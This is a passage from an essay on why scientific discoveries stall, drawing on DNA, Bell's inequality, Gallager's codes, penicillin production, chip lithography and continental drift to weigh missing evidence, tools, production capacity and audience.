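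The result suggested that the DNA enters the cell and directs the production of new viruses, while most of the protein stays outside. Hershey and Chase wrote more cautiously that the DNA "has some function" and warned against drawing further chemical conclusions. They had not ruled out that other sulfur-free material had also entered the cell. According to Cobb, Hershey still argued in 1953 that DNA was probably not the only thing that determined heredity.

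### Data, theory or belief

Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, asked why Avery's result did not immediately lead to a new paradigm. Stent answers that geneticists could not build on it until Chargaff had refuted the tetranucleotide hypothesis. In 1950, twenty eminent geneticists wrote essays for the fiftieth anniversary of their field. Only one gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the active material was pure DNA. Hermann Muller's essay on the nature of the gene mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. Stent remembers that opinion changed immediately and dramatically after Hershey and Chase published.

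Hook thinks the response depended on the field. In his account, other microbiologists quickly repeated the work in other bacteria, while most geneticists, who could neither judge nor use the result, ignored it.

Replication seems to have been slower than Hook implies. André Boivin, a French bacteriologist, soon reported transformation in *E. coli*, but Cobb says that few people accepted his results and that transformation did not work in any other species at the time. Stegenga lists a successful experiment on a different bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, but it dates from 1953. Some geneticists also tried harder than Hook suggests. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), Lederberg recalls that his first laboratory project was an attempt to transform a mould with DNA, which he did not report because it failed. He adds that when he and Tatum announced genetic recombination in bacteria in 1946,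 the audience kept asking whether they had merely seen another case of transformation.

Lederberg also points out that the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote in 1945 that Avery's results suggested the "chemical isolation and transfer of a gene". This is a problem for Stent's argument, because at least one leading geneticist had made the logical connection within about a year, though nobody could supply a mechanism. Stent's criterion does not distinguish clearly between a discovery that nobody can relate to accepted knowledge and one that people can relate to it but cannot explain. Lederberg wrote a separate rebuttal, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which *Scientific American* did not publish. Stent may have had a personal reason to think the neglect reasonable, since he joined Delbrück's group in 1948 and admits that he failed to appreciate the discovery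 himself.

The main thing missing was probably data of a different kind from what Avery already had. The best evidence is that a weaker experiment, Hershey and Chase's in 1952, persuaded more people. The National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* calls their work less careful than Avery's, but says that many scientists took it as the final confirmation. Stegenga adds that it was just as open to the objection about stray protein. It should not have satisfied scientists who were waiting only for a cleaner experiment. They were easier to persuade by then because other evidence had changed. Chargaff had shown that DNA varied, bacteria turned out to have genes, and a second method now agreed with the first.

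Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Avery's results were 20 times as likely if genes are made of DNA as if a trace of protein was responsible. A biologist who initially gave DNA a 1 percent chance of being the genetic material should have raised that to about 17 percent, which is high enough to justify staying interested while continuing to work on something else. After Chargaff's measurements, the same biologist might have started at 50 percent, and Avery's original results would then have justified raising that to about 95 percent.

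A new theory mattered less, since many biologists had already changed their minds by the time James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in 1953, although Cobb says it was the decisive evidence for some. Disbelief also played some part. René Dubos, a colleague of Avery's, thought that some members of Delbrück's circle found ordinary chemistry slow and pedestrian. In the late 1950s, leading textbooks still described genes as proteins or as mixtures of protein and nucleic acid, though the evidence by then left little reason for doubt.

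The discovery only partly stalled. Stegenga found that other scientists cited the 1944 paper more than 300 times between 1945 and 1954, and the paper led Chargaff to collect some of the missing evidence. The eight-year delay was also short compared with Mendel's.

### Einstein's question and Bell's inequality

In their paper, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen raised a question that took much longer to settle. They considered two particles that interact and then move apart. According to quantum mechanics, measuring one can let a physicist predict with certainty the result of the same measurement on the other. They reasoned that if nothing done to the first particle can instantly disturb the second, the second must have had a definite value all along. Quantum mechanics does not include such values, so they concluded that it was incomplete. Einstein hoped that a fuller theory would supply the missing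 "hidden variables".

Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes the paper as dormant for half a century, until experimenters could test it. That is roughly right, but for the first 29 years physicists did not know what to test. Hidden variables seemed able to reproduce every prediction of quantum mechanics, which would have left no measurement that could distinguish the two. In 1964 Bell showed that hidden variables cannot do this if influences cannot travel instantly between the particles. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version of his result that could be tested with real equipment.

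In their version, a source sends out pairs of photons, the particles of light, in opposite directions. At each end, the experimenter sets a polariser to one of two angles, *a* or *a′* on the left and *b* or *b′* on the right. Each photon gives one of two results, which count as +1 and −1. The experimenter multiplies the two results for each pair and averages over many pairs. The average, E(*a*,*b*), is +1 if the two sides always agree and −1 if they always differ. Four such averages make up the quantity

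S = E(*a*,*b*) + E(*a*,*b′*) + E(*a′*,*b*) − E(*a′*,*b′*).

Now suppose that hidden variables fix in advance how each photon will respond to either angle, and that the setting on one side cannot affect the other side. Each pair then has four definite values: A and A′ on the left, and B and B′ on the right, all either +1 or −1. Its contribution to S is

A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Either way the pair contributes exactly +2 or −2, so the average over all pairs must satisfy

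−2 ≤ S ≤ 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts a value above this limit. For suitably entangled photons, the average is the cosine of twice the angle between the two polarisers. Let *a* be 0°, *a′* 45°, *b* 22.5° and *b′* −22.5°. In three of the four combinations the polarisers are 22.5° apart, so each average is 0.707. In the fourth they are 67.5° apart, so the average is −0.707. Because the formula subtracts the fourth, S is 2√2, or about 2.83.

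Once physicists had this inequality, equipment became the main obstacle. Stuart Freedman and Clauser carried out the first test in 1972 with light from calcium atoms. The source was so weak that they needed about 200 hours of measurements. Their result agreed with quantum mechanics, but Holt and Francis Pipkin soon obtained the opposite result at Harvard. Works in Progress attributes the conflict to the poor equipment of the time, particularly inefficient polarisers. These also let through only one of the two polarisations, so the experimenters could not tell a photon the polariser had blocked from one the detector had missed. In 1976 Edward Fry and Randall Thompson used a laser to produce a brighter source and collected their data in 80 minutes. Their result also agreed with quantum mechanics.

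Alain Aspect's group near Paris settled the matter for most physicists in the early 1980s. The group used lasers to produce a strong, stable source of photons. In one experiment, it also used polarisers that sent the two polarisations to separate detectors, so it could record both results.

| | Value of S |
|---|---|
| Largest value that local hidden variables allow | 2 |
| Quantum prediction with perfect equipment | 2.83 |
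| Quantum prediction for the actual equipment of Aspect, Philippe Grangier and Gérard Roger (1982) | 2.70 ± 0.05 |
| Their measured value | 2.697 ± 0.015 |

The measured value is more than 40 standard errors above the limit. But the detectors missed most of the photons, so a determined sceptic could suppose that the ones they caught were unrepresentative. A group in Delft removed this objection in 2015, with detectors 1.3 kilometres apart and a method that counted every trial. Its result, 2.42 ± 0.20, was less precise but much harder to doubt.

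A lack of tools therefore explains the delay from 1969 to the early 1980s quite well. It does not explain the delay before 1964, because a physicist with Aspect's lasers in 1950 would not have known which angles to compare or what result to look for. Bell's argument needs only a page or so of algebra, so somebody could probably have found it in the 1930s, but many physicists thought that Niels Bohr had already answered Einstein, or that the question belonged to philosophy. Missing theory and lack of interest together best explain the earlier delay.

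*Kissed by a prince* also describes simpler cases from physics. In 1947 Philip Wallace calculated how electrons would behave in a single layer of graphite, now called graphene. His paper received little notice for 56 years, until Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov found a way to make such layers. In 1957 Rolf Landauer described how electrons pass through very small, cold and clean circuits. Experimenters could not build such devices until the 1980s, and in 1988 two groups discovered that the conductance of these circuits rises in fixed steps. In both cases the theory already existed, and experimenters mainly had to make something to measure.

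### Gallager's codes

An idea can also wait for tools after its author has shown that it should work. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate of reliable transmission, called its capacity. Below this rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. But his proof did not provide a code that anyone could decode in a reasonable time. Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invented a promising kind of code in 1960 and published it over the next three years.

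Gallager's codes use parity checks. The sender adds extra bits to the message so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. If noise flips a bit, the groups that include it then contain an odd number of 1s. A long code with many overlapping groups can correct many errors, but the obvious way to decode it is to compare the received signal with every possible message, and there are about 10^301 possible messages of 1,000 bits.

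Gallager solved this by keeping the groups small and putting each bit in only a few of them, which is why engineers call these low-density parity-check codes. The receiver first estimates from the signal how likely each bit is to be a 1. Then, within every group, it works out what the other bits imply about each bit and revises its estimates accordingly. It repeats this until every group has an even number of 1s or it gives up. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the length of the block.

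That was still too much work for the computers of the time. A block of 10,000 bits in which each bit belongs to three groups has 30,000 links between bits and groups, and each round requires a calculation in both directions along every link. Twenty rounds take 1.2 million calculations per block, so a receiver handling a million bits a second would need 120 million calculations a second. The IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers of the early 1960s, could do about 230,000 additions a second. It would have been about 500 times too slow even if each calculation were a single addition. A slower connection would have needed less computing, but few users could have put a mainframe at the receiving end.

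Engineers mostly chose codes that simpler circuits could decode, and Gallager's fell out of use. In 1993 a French group led by Claude Berrou presented "turbo codes", which are also decoded by repeated estimation and came surprisingly close to Shannon's limit. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes in the mid-1990s and found that they performed about as well. Satellite television, Wi-Fi and 5G mobile networks now use codes of Gallager's type.

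Computing power was clearly a binding constraint in the 1960s, but less clearly so for the whole 30 years. Michael Tanner published a generalisation of Gallager's codes in 1981 and got little response. By 1993 at the latest, electronics could run this kind of decoding, since turbo codes depended on it. Yet people returned to Gallager's work only after turbo codes succeeded. The last part of the stall was therefore probably due to a lack of attention, as it was with Polanyi's theory.

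### How missing tools and missing evidence overlap

The tools missing for Gallager's codes were mainly needed to use them. More often, an idea stalls because the tools to obtain evidence for it are missing. In 1911 the pathologist Peyton Rous filtered the cells and bacteria out of an extract from a chicken's tumour, injected the extract into a healthy chicken, and gave it cancer. The cause was a virus, but Rous could not isolate it. Works in Progress reports that other scientists did not recognise the finding's importance until after 1951, when researchers isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. Rous received a Nobel Prize in 1966, 55 years after his paper. Continental drift also had to wait for instruments that could survey the ocean floor.

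The same thing happened on a smaller scale with DNA. Chargaff measured the bases with paper chromatography, a way of separating tiny amounts of similar chemicals that British biochemists introduced only in 1944. Hershey and Chase relied on radioactive elements, which became plentiful after the war, when nuclear reactors began to make them. Avery's critics could not simply have collected the evidence that later convinced them in 1944. Missing evidence did hold the idea back, but it was missing partly because researchers lacked the tools to obtain it.

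Evidence can also be missing because nobody has looked for it, even when the tools are good enough. Lederberg thought this happened with transformation before Avery's paper. He found it more remarkable that microbiologists and geneticists had neglected Griffith's discovery from 1928 until the war than that some of them had been slow to accept Avery's. They could have tried to transfer traits other than the capsule, which would have made it clearer that transformation was a general process of heredity. He estimated that these experiments were technically possible at least 20 years before anyone did them.

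Twenty years may overstate the delay. Transformation was an unreliable technique before Avery's group improved it. Batches of broth and serum varied unpredictably, and only one of the four rough strains that the group isolated responded. In 1951 Rollin Hotchkiss transferred a second kind of trait, resistance to penicillin, which researchers could not have studied in 1931. But other traits were available, and Lederberg is probably right that somebody could have done a useful experiment well before 1951.

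When the tools exist, one person with an ordinary laboratory may be able to supply the missing evidence. Palmer's search for stomach bacteria, for example, might have succeeded with a silver stain. But people usually leave an easy experiment undone because they do not expect it to show anything, so it is hard to say whether the idea lacked evidence or an audience that thought the evidence worth collecting.

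## The view that production capacity was missing

Many ideas may have stalled for lack of production capacity after people had seen them work and believed in them. This view fits Brian Potter's finding that most inventions could not have come much earlier. It is most plausible for drugs, devices and machines, which have to be made before they can help anyone.

### From one example to a supply

A *working example* is a single copy that works as intended, often with its inventor there to adjust it. *Reliable manufacture* means that other people can make copies and expect nearly all of them to work. *Manufacture at scale* means making as many as people need at a price they will pay. Some inventors never complete even one working example. Charles Babbage, for example, never finished a full-size calculating engine.

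Getting from one example to reliable manufacture usually takes new knowledge, such as a better material or a more exact way to shape a part. Large-scale production then takes factories, raw materials, workers and somebody willing to pay for them. It often takes more new knowledge too, because a process that works in a flask may fail in a large tank.

The ballpoint pen took about sixty years to get this far. John Loud, an American inventor, patented one in 1888 for marking leather, wood and coarse wrapping paper. A small steel ball turned in a socket and carried ink onto the surface. The pen worked on rough materials but was unsuitable for writing letters, and it never became a commercial product.

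The hard part was matching the ball, the socket and the ink. A pen leaks if the ball is loose or the ink is thin, and stops writing if the ball is tight or the ink is very thick. Ink also thins as it warms, so a pen that works on a desk may leak in a pocket. László Bíró, a Hungarian journalist, noticed that newspaper ink dried quickly without smudging, but it was too thick for a fountain pen. He and his brother György developed a thick ink that a rolling ball could spread, and he patented the pen in 1938. Early versions were expensive and unreliable. One that went on sale in New York in 1945 cost $12.50 and often leaked. Marcel Bich's company began selling a cheap, dependable ballpoint in France in 1950, after investing in machinery that could shape the metal parts precisely.

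Nobody seems to have doubted after 1888 that a ball could carry ink, so the ballpoint pen probably stalled in production. A large factory would not have ended the stall before Bíró, though, because its pens would have leaked. Weak demand may also have contributed, since people who wrote a lot could already buy a decent fountain pen.

### Penicillin before the factories

Penicillin is a better-documented case, and scale mattered much more in it. On 3 September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to St Mary's Hospital in London and sorted through dishes of *Staphylococcus*, bacteria that cause boils and abscesses. A mould had contaminated one dish, and the area around the mould was clear of bacteria. Fleming found that liquid from the mould killed many harmful species. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his assistants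 tried to isolate the active substance, but it was very unstable and they produced only crude solutions.

Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned treatment only in passing, although he had also found that the liquid did not harm the tissue of laboratory animals, as Costello (1966) notes in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*. Penicillin's main use at first was to separate bacteria it killed from those it did not. Harold Raistrick, a biochemist in London, also tried and failed to purify it. Gaynes (2017) writes in *The Discovery of Penicillin* that nobody made progress on purification for a decade, though Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked. Interest in drugs against bacteria had faded by the early 1930s and revived when the first sulfa drugs came onto the market later in the decade.

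Only part of this period was a production stall. Nobody had shown that penicillin could cure an infected animal, so the idea of using it as a drug lacked evidence. Nobody had a method of purifying it either, and few people were looking for one because of general pessimism.

A team at Oxford University supplied both the method and the evidence. Ernst Chain had come across Fleming's paper, and in 1939 his supervisor, Howard Florey, assembled a group to work on penicillin. They grew the mould on the surface of a broth, and it released penicillin into the liquid. Norman Heatley moved the penicillin from the filtered broth into a solvent, amyl acetate, and then back into clean water, which left many impurities behind. Edward Abraham removed more of them by passing the solution through a column of alumina, then a new technique. In 1940 the team injected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave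 four of them penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive.

The first patient was Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman who had scratched his mouth while pruning roses. An infection from the scratch had spread to his eyes, face and lungs. The Oxford team began injections on 12 February 1941, and he improved greatly within days. Then the penicillin ran out, and he died within weeks.

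Penicillin remained scarce despite the team's efforts. To supply its animal experiments and trials, the team had to process up to 500 litres of mould liquid a week. It grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and hired young women at £2 a week to tend the cultures. Other patients did better than Alexander, so by the middle of 1941 the team had a drug that worked but could not make enough of it. The shortage also limited the evidence, because doctors needed far more penicillin to run the large trials that would confirm the early results.

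### Learning to grow the mould

In the summer of 1941 Florey and Heatley went to the United States and soon reached a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation. The Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* reports that work there began on 15 July, the day after they arrived.

The first gains came from changing what the mould was fed. Andrew Moyer replaced the sucrose in the Oxford broth with lactose, which raised the yield significantly. He then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and the yield rose tenfold. This was partly luck, because the laboratory had been looking for a use for the liquor and tried it in nearly everything it fermented. Later the researchers added phenylacetic acid, which the mould can build into the penicillin molecule, and the yield rose again.

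Growing the mould on a surface also used space very inefficiently. A 10,000-gallon tank, the size manufacturers eventually used, holds about 38,000 litres. The same amount of broth spread two centimetres deep in trays would cover about 1,900 square metres. The alternative was to grow the mould throughout a tank, with a stirrer and a stream of air to supply oxygen. But Florey's mould produced only traces of penicillin when submerged.

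The Peoria laboratory therefore looked for a different mould. Charles Thom, the Department of Agriculture's expert on *Penicillium*, had a collection of 1,000 strains, but only one besides Fleming's made penicillin. People sent soil samples from around the world, but the best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market and produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Researchers elsewhere exposed it to X-rays and then ultraviolet light, and picked out mutants that produced even more. If the gains from the corn-steep liquor and the cantaloupe strain multiplied, they would have raised the yield 60-fold without bigger tanks.

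Drug companies then had to make the process work in large tanks, with a mould that John L. Smith of Pfizer called "as temperamental as an opera singer". Air bubbling through corn-steep liquor caused severe foaming, which Squibb stopped with an additive. The tanks also needed new systems for cooling and stirring. Up to two-thirds of the penicillin could break down during purification, so workers had to extract it cold, and eventually they freeze-dried it.

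All of these steps required new knowledge, which money alone would not have replaced. In 1941 a rich buyer could have paid for more trays and bedpans, but not for a working deep tank.

Some of the knowledge needed to mass-produce penicillin was older than its use as a drug. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* points out that American firms were already growing other moulds in large vats to make acids. Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919. Without this experience, developing the tanks for penicillin would probably have taken longer, so the drug might have been harder to mass-produce if Fleming had discovered it 20 years earlier.

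### Getting companies to build

Florey spent part of his 1941 visit trying to interest drug companies in penicillin, and the immediate results disappointed him. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had already done some research on it, but the clinical evidence was still limited. He had more success with an old friend, Alfred Newton Richards, who chaired the federal government's wartime Committee on Medical Research. Richards told the companies that they would be serving the national interest and that federal support might follow.

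In December 1941, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the heads of four companies met government scientists in New York. George W. Merck had doubted that existing methods could ever produce enough penicillin. Robert Coghill of the Peoria laboratory then described the results with corn-steep liquor. Coghill later recalled that Merck immediately said that if his own laboratory could confirm the results, industry could and would make the kilogram Florey wanted.

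Merck had doubted penicillin's yield, not its effectiveness, and a better yield removed those doubts. The United States' entry into the war must have helped too, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Coghill's figures.

Companies also worried that chemists might learn to synthesise the drug, which would have made fermentation plants worthless. The fear was reasonable, though Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* reported in December 1943 that synthesis was still impossible because nobody knew what penicillin was made of. The Good Science Project describes Pfizer's board discussing the risks of production and deciding to accept them.

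### The wartime programme

By March 1942 the United States had produced enough penicillin to treat one patient, and by June Merck had supplied enough for ten more. Pilot plants could not produce much more than that. In September 1943 BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* quoted the Army's Surgeon General as saying that the country could treat only a few hundred cases a week. Gaynes writes that stocks met the needs of the Allied forces by that month, but given the Surgeon General's estimate, that date seems too early.

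The War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, took charge of expanding penicillin production in 1943. It investigated more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them top priority for building materials. On 1 March 1944 Pfizer opened the first large-scale commercial plant for growing the mould in deep tanks, in Brooklyn. By May, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*, American factories were making 100 billion units a month, 250 times as much as a year before.

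A million units of pure penicillin weigh about 0.6 grams, so the American Chemical Society's production figures convert roughly as follows:

| Year | US output (billions of units) | Equivalent weight of pure penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 13 kilograms |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1 tonne |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 | 4 tonnes |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 80 tonnes |

HistoryNet gives slightly different totals for 1944 and 1945, but by either count output rose nearly 80-fold in the first year. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. If a course of treatment took a million units, its cost would have fallen from $200 to under a dollar.

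People wanted penicillin before they could have it. The Army received 85 percent of American output in 1944. Chester Keefer, a Boston doctor, had to ration the rest among civilians, and families wrote to beg him for it. He released it only when other treatments had failed. Ordinary pharmacies could sell it from 15 March 1945.

Researchers in occupied Europe had much of the basic knowledge but far less production capacity. The Institut Pasteur in Paris had Fleming's mould and began work with the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc in 1942. Gaynes reports that the French made enough for only about 30 patients before the war ended. In Delft, scientists at a Dutch yeast factory started with only Fleming's 1929 paper and a collection of moulds, and grew penicillin in milk bottles from July 1944 to March 1945. A Swiss journal article describing the Allies' methods, smuggled to them in the summer of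 1944, also helped. Secrecy and wartime shortages make the comparison with the United States imperfect, but it suggests that knowing how to make a drug is not enough to supply it.

Mass production of penicillin began about 15 years after Fleming's paper. Missing production capacity explains about the last three years of that delay well, but only partly explains the earlier years.

### Waiting for other technologies

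Economists who study innovation argue more generally that a new technology is often useful only in combination with others, so it may have to wait until they are good enough. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this point in a 1963 study of American machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) summarises his argument that users could often benefit from a better machine only after drills and cutting materials had improved too. Better cutting materials also depended on better machines. Around 1900 a new kind of steel made it possible to cut metal much faster, but existing machines could not withstand the strain, and their makers had to redesign them.

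Such dependencies can form a chain. *War Production in 1944*, a report on the American war effort, describes a very large bomber, the B-15, which the US Army obtained about two years before the war. It set records for range and load, but it was too slow and could not fly high enough, because nobody made engines powerful enough for its size. The main reason was that the fuel of the time would have made such engines knock, burning unevenly and damaging them. Better aircraft design could not have solved this. Later bombers of similar ambition, such as the B-29, had to wait until refineries could produce high-octane fuel in quantity.

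The management researchers Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor tested the idea on the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. They asked why some new generations replaced the old one almost at once while others took many years or failed. They studied all ten new generations that reached the market between 1972 and 2009, using detailed sales data, trade journals and interviews with 32 industry experts. For each generation, they measured the time from the first sale to the year its market share overtook that of the older machine.

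The industry suits the question because ignorance or disbelief is unlikely to explain why a new machine would fail to sell. Every new machine could print finer detail than the one it was meant to replace. Customers knew about the new machines and badly wanted finer detail.

These machines shine light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, called a resist. The width of the smallest feature that they can print is

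resolution = *k*₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, depends mainly on the lens. A smaller value is better. The manufacturer of the machine controls λ and NA, but *k*₁ depends on the mask and resist, which the chip maker has to combine with the machine.

Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that an old machine uses 248-nanometre light, with an NA of 0.6 and a *k*₁ of 0.5. It can print features of about 207 nanometres. A new machine with 193-nanometre light and the same NA and *k*₁ should print features of about 161 nanometres. But if the only resist that works with the new light is poor and raises *k*₁ to 0.7, the features will be about 225 nanometres, larger than the old machine's. A better resist for the old machine might lower its *k*₁ to 0.4 and its feature size to about 165 nanometres, close to what was expected of the new machine.

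Adner and Kapoor therefore expected the speed of replacement to depend on whether the new machine had to wait for masks and resists, and on how much room the old technology had to improve.

| Masks and resists for the new machine | Room to improve the old technology | Expected replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little | Fastest |
| Ready | A lot | Slower, with both in use for some time |
| Not ready | Little | A long wait, then a rapid change |
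| Not ready | A lot | Slowest |

They found strong support for this pattern. Machines that used 193-nanometre light with a layer of water between lens and wafer took over quickly. The earlier 248- and 193-nanometre machines took longer. Machines based on X-rays, electron beams and 157-nanometre light never came into wide use, despite years of development. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor mentioned one new technology that performed three or four times better than the old one but lacked something users needed to go with it. He compared it to an excellent camera for which nobody sells good enough film.

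The study covers only ten cases from one industry. Adner and Kapoor also rated each generation's difficulties as just high or low, and they relied partly on interviews with people who already knew which machines had failed, which could have made the pattern look neater than it was. A poor resist could arguably count as either missing production capacity or a missing tool. The necessary material sometimes did not exist in time and sometimes cost too much. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that a better technology can stall even when its audience is informed and eager.

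### Money and will

A sceptic could reply that production capacity depends mostly on money. Companies build factories when somebody pays for them, so an idea that "nobody could make" may be one that nobody would fund. In that case, the idea stalled for lack of a receptive audience, because potential funders believed it but saw no reason to act.

The history of penicillin gives this objection some support. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalls that a politician named Cannon told her penicillin had cost nothing to discover. She took Florey to see him, and Florey explained that putting the drug into production had cost over $8 million of federal money, besides what the companies spent. That was a lot for a laboratory, but only about 0.4 percent of the roughly $2 billion the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. According to MIT Technology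 Review, the two programmes sometimes competed for equipment.

Government priorities also partly limited British capacity. *Alexander Fleming*, a reassessment of his career, attributes the slow expansion in Britain to air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials. The government could have moved some workers and materials to penicillin from other war industries, though it could not have stopped the raids. It probably had good reasons not to move them in 1941, when only a handful of patients had received the drug.

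The chip-printing machines count against the objection because plenty of people were willing to pay for them. Kapoor was surprised by how much companies and governments had invested in new generations, often hundreds of millions of dollars. Under industry plans, a new machine was usually supposed to reach the mainstream in three to five years, but more often than not it took twice as long, and in many cases it never happened. More money might have helped in some of these cases, but a lack of will does not explain the delays and failures.

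Refusing to pay can be a sensible response to missing capacity. Kapoor found that the first companies to adopt a technology did significantly worse than later ones when the things it depended on were far from ready. One test is whether the idea's benefits would have exceeded its cost, given what people knew how to make at the time. If not, the cause was missing production capacity, even if an investor's refusal was the immediate reason nothing happened. If the benefits were clearly larger and the people with the money still refused, the cause was a missing audience.

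By this test, the drug companies that turned Florey down in the summer of 1941 were probably not at fault, since they had seen little clinical evidence and the yields were very low. Their hesitation caused a delay of only a few months, because the important meeting took place that December. The War Production Board's delay until 1943 is harder to judge. It acted as the trials were showing how well penicillin worked, but the trials had been slow partly because there was so little penicillin to test. A government that committed to deep tanks in early 1942, before the trials were complete, might have saved a year, but it would have been relying on a process that nobody had yet made work at that size.

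## Whether the cause of a stall can be identified

Every diagnosis of a stall rests on a claim about what would have happened if some event had been different, such as the suggestion that an earlier commitment to deep tanks might have saved a year. People who blame the audience, the evidence or the factories can agree on all the events and still disagree about such claims.

### The counterfactual test

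We can look for the binding constraint by supposing that somebody had supplied one missing thing at a particular date during the stall, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether the idea would then have taken effect within a few years.

The condition "leave everything else as it was" needs some care, because new evidence changes minds, as Chargaff's measurements probably did among Avery's critics. It seems best to let people's opinions change but hold fixed how they respond to evidence.

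The test can also mislead when several things are missing at once. In 1935 nobody had purified penicillin, and nobody had shown that it could cure an infected animal. Neither advance alone would have put the drug into hospitals, so the test identifies neither gap as a cause, though both mattered. We then have to imagine filling the gaps in combination and look for the smallest combination that would have worked. Four possible gaps give 15 combinations, and nobody can work through them all with confidence for a real case. This is a reason to distrust any account that gives a single cause for a stall of several decades.

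### When the last missing thing arrives

A simple rule, which is only an illustration, shows why the diagnosis matters. Suppose that an idea needs evidence, tools, production capacity and a receptive audience, and that each arrives in its own year regardless of the others. Call those years E, T, P and A. The idea takes effect when the last one arrives:

year of effect = max(E, T, P, A).

*Bypassing* one of the four requirements (evidence, tools, production capacity or an audience) means getting the idea's effect without supplying that requirement. This saves time only if the requirement would have been the last to arrive, and the time saved is the gap between it and the second-to-last.

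| Evidence and tools | Production | Audience | Idea takes effect | Gain from bypassing the audience | Gain from bypassing production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 40 | Year 40 | 15 years | None |
| Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 25 | Year 40 | None | 15 years |
| Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 40 | Year 40 | None | None |

In the second row, the audience resists for 25 years. Historians could find many scornful reviews from that period, and the reviews might well be unfair, but a more receptive audience would not have shortened the stall because nobody could make the product until year 40. In the third row, bypassing both production and the audience would save 30 years, while bypassing only one would save none.

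Even in the first row, the lack of an audience is what sustains the stall only from year 25. Before that, at least two things are missing, and supplying just one of them would not have ended the stall.

The gain also depends on when production became possible, a date that historians can rarely find. If that date in the first row had been year 38 instead of year 25, bypassing the audience would have gained only two years. But nobody tries to manufacture a product while there is no demand for it, so there may be no record of when manufacture became possible. A historian could correctly blame the audience for the last part of a stall without knowing how long that part lasted.

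The rule fails when one missing thing helps to supply another. For example, a willing audience can pay for production. Suppose production arrives in year 40 in the second row only because people began paying for it in year 25 and the work took 15 years. Persuading them in year 10 would have brought production forward to year 25, a gain of 15 years where the rule predicts none. Bypassing the audience would not have helped in the same way unless somebody else paid for the work. Production can also affect evidence, as when the shortage of penicillin slowed its trials.

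Nobody can rerun history with one factor changed to see why a discovery stalled. Occasionally, though, some people got what was missing, such as a tool or a piece of evidence, before others did, or someone supplied it much later to see what would happen. These cases are imperfect experiments, but they are a better way to identify the cause than guessing.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and since drifted apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, that similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic, and that some places that are now hot, such as India, have traces of ancient ice sheets. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, did not accept the idea until the 1960s. Each of the four causes could arguably explain the delay.

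Those who blame the audience can point out that Wegener was an outsider to geology and that his theory threatened much settled work. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that American geologists also disliked his way of reasoning. They thought a scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the facts, and Wegener seemed to be collecting facts to support one. Geologists in southern Africa, who worked among the rocks Wegener cited, were more receptive. Alexander du Toit, the best known of them, published a book in 1937 that greatly extended the comparison with South America. So the idea had some effect where it had a willing audience, but du Toit's group could not settle the question for everyone else. This suggests that more willing readers elsewhere would have produced little more than a respectable minority view.

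The evidence was also weaker than it looks now. Sunken land bridges could have explained the matching fossils, although Wegener argued, correctly, that light continental rock would not sink into the denser rock below. Measurements that he took as direct proof put Greenland's movement away from Europe at more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move the continents.

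The usual explanation for the stall, that geologists knew of no force that could move the continents, does poorly on the counterfactual test. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, which is close to the modern view, but his proposal did not end the stall. In the 1960s, geologists accepted that the continents move before they agreed on what drives them.

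Geologists changed their minds because of evidence from the sea floor that they could not have obtained in Wegener's time. Echo sounders showed a continuous ridge through the oceans. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at these ridges and spreads away on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews saw how to test this. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. If the floor spreads, it should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, in the same order on each side.

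The widths of the stripes should also match the dates of the reversals, which other researchers were working out from lava on land. If the most recent reversal happened 780,000 years ago and the matching edge lies 35 kilometres from the ridge, the floor on that side has moved about 4.5 centimetres a year. The older edges should lie at distances that fit their dates. In 1966 a magnetic profile from the research ship *Eltanin*, taken across a ridge in the South Pacific, was almost perfectly symmetrical. Within about two years most specialists had accepted that the continents move.

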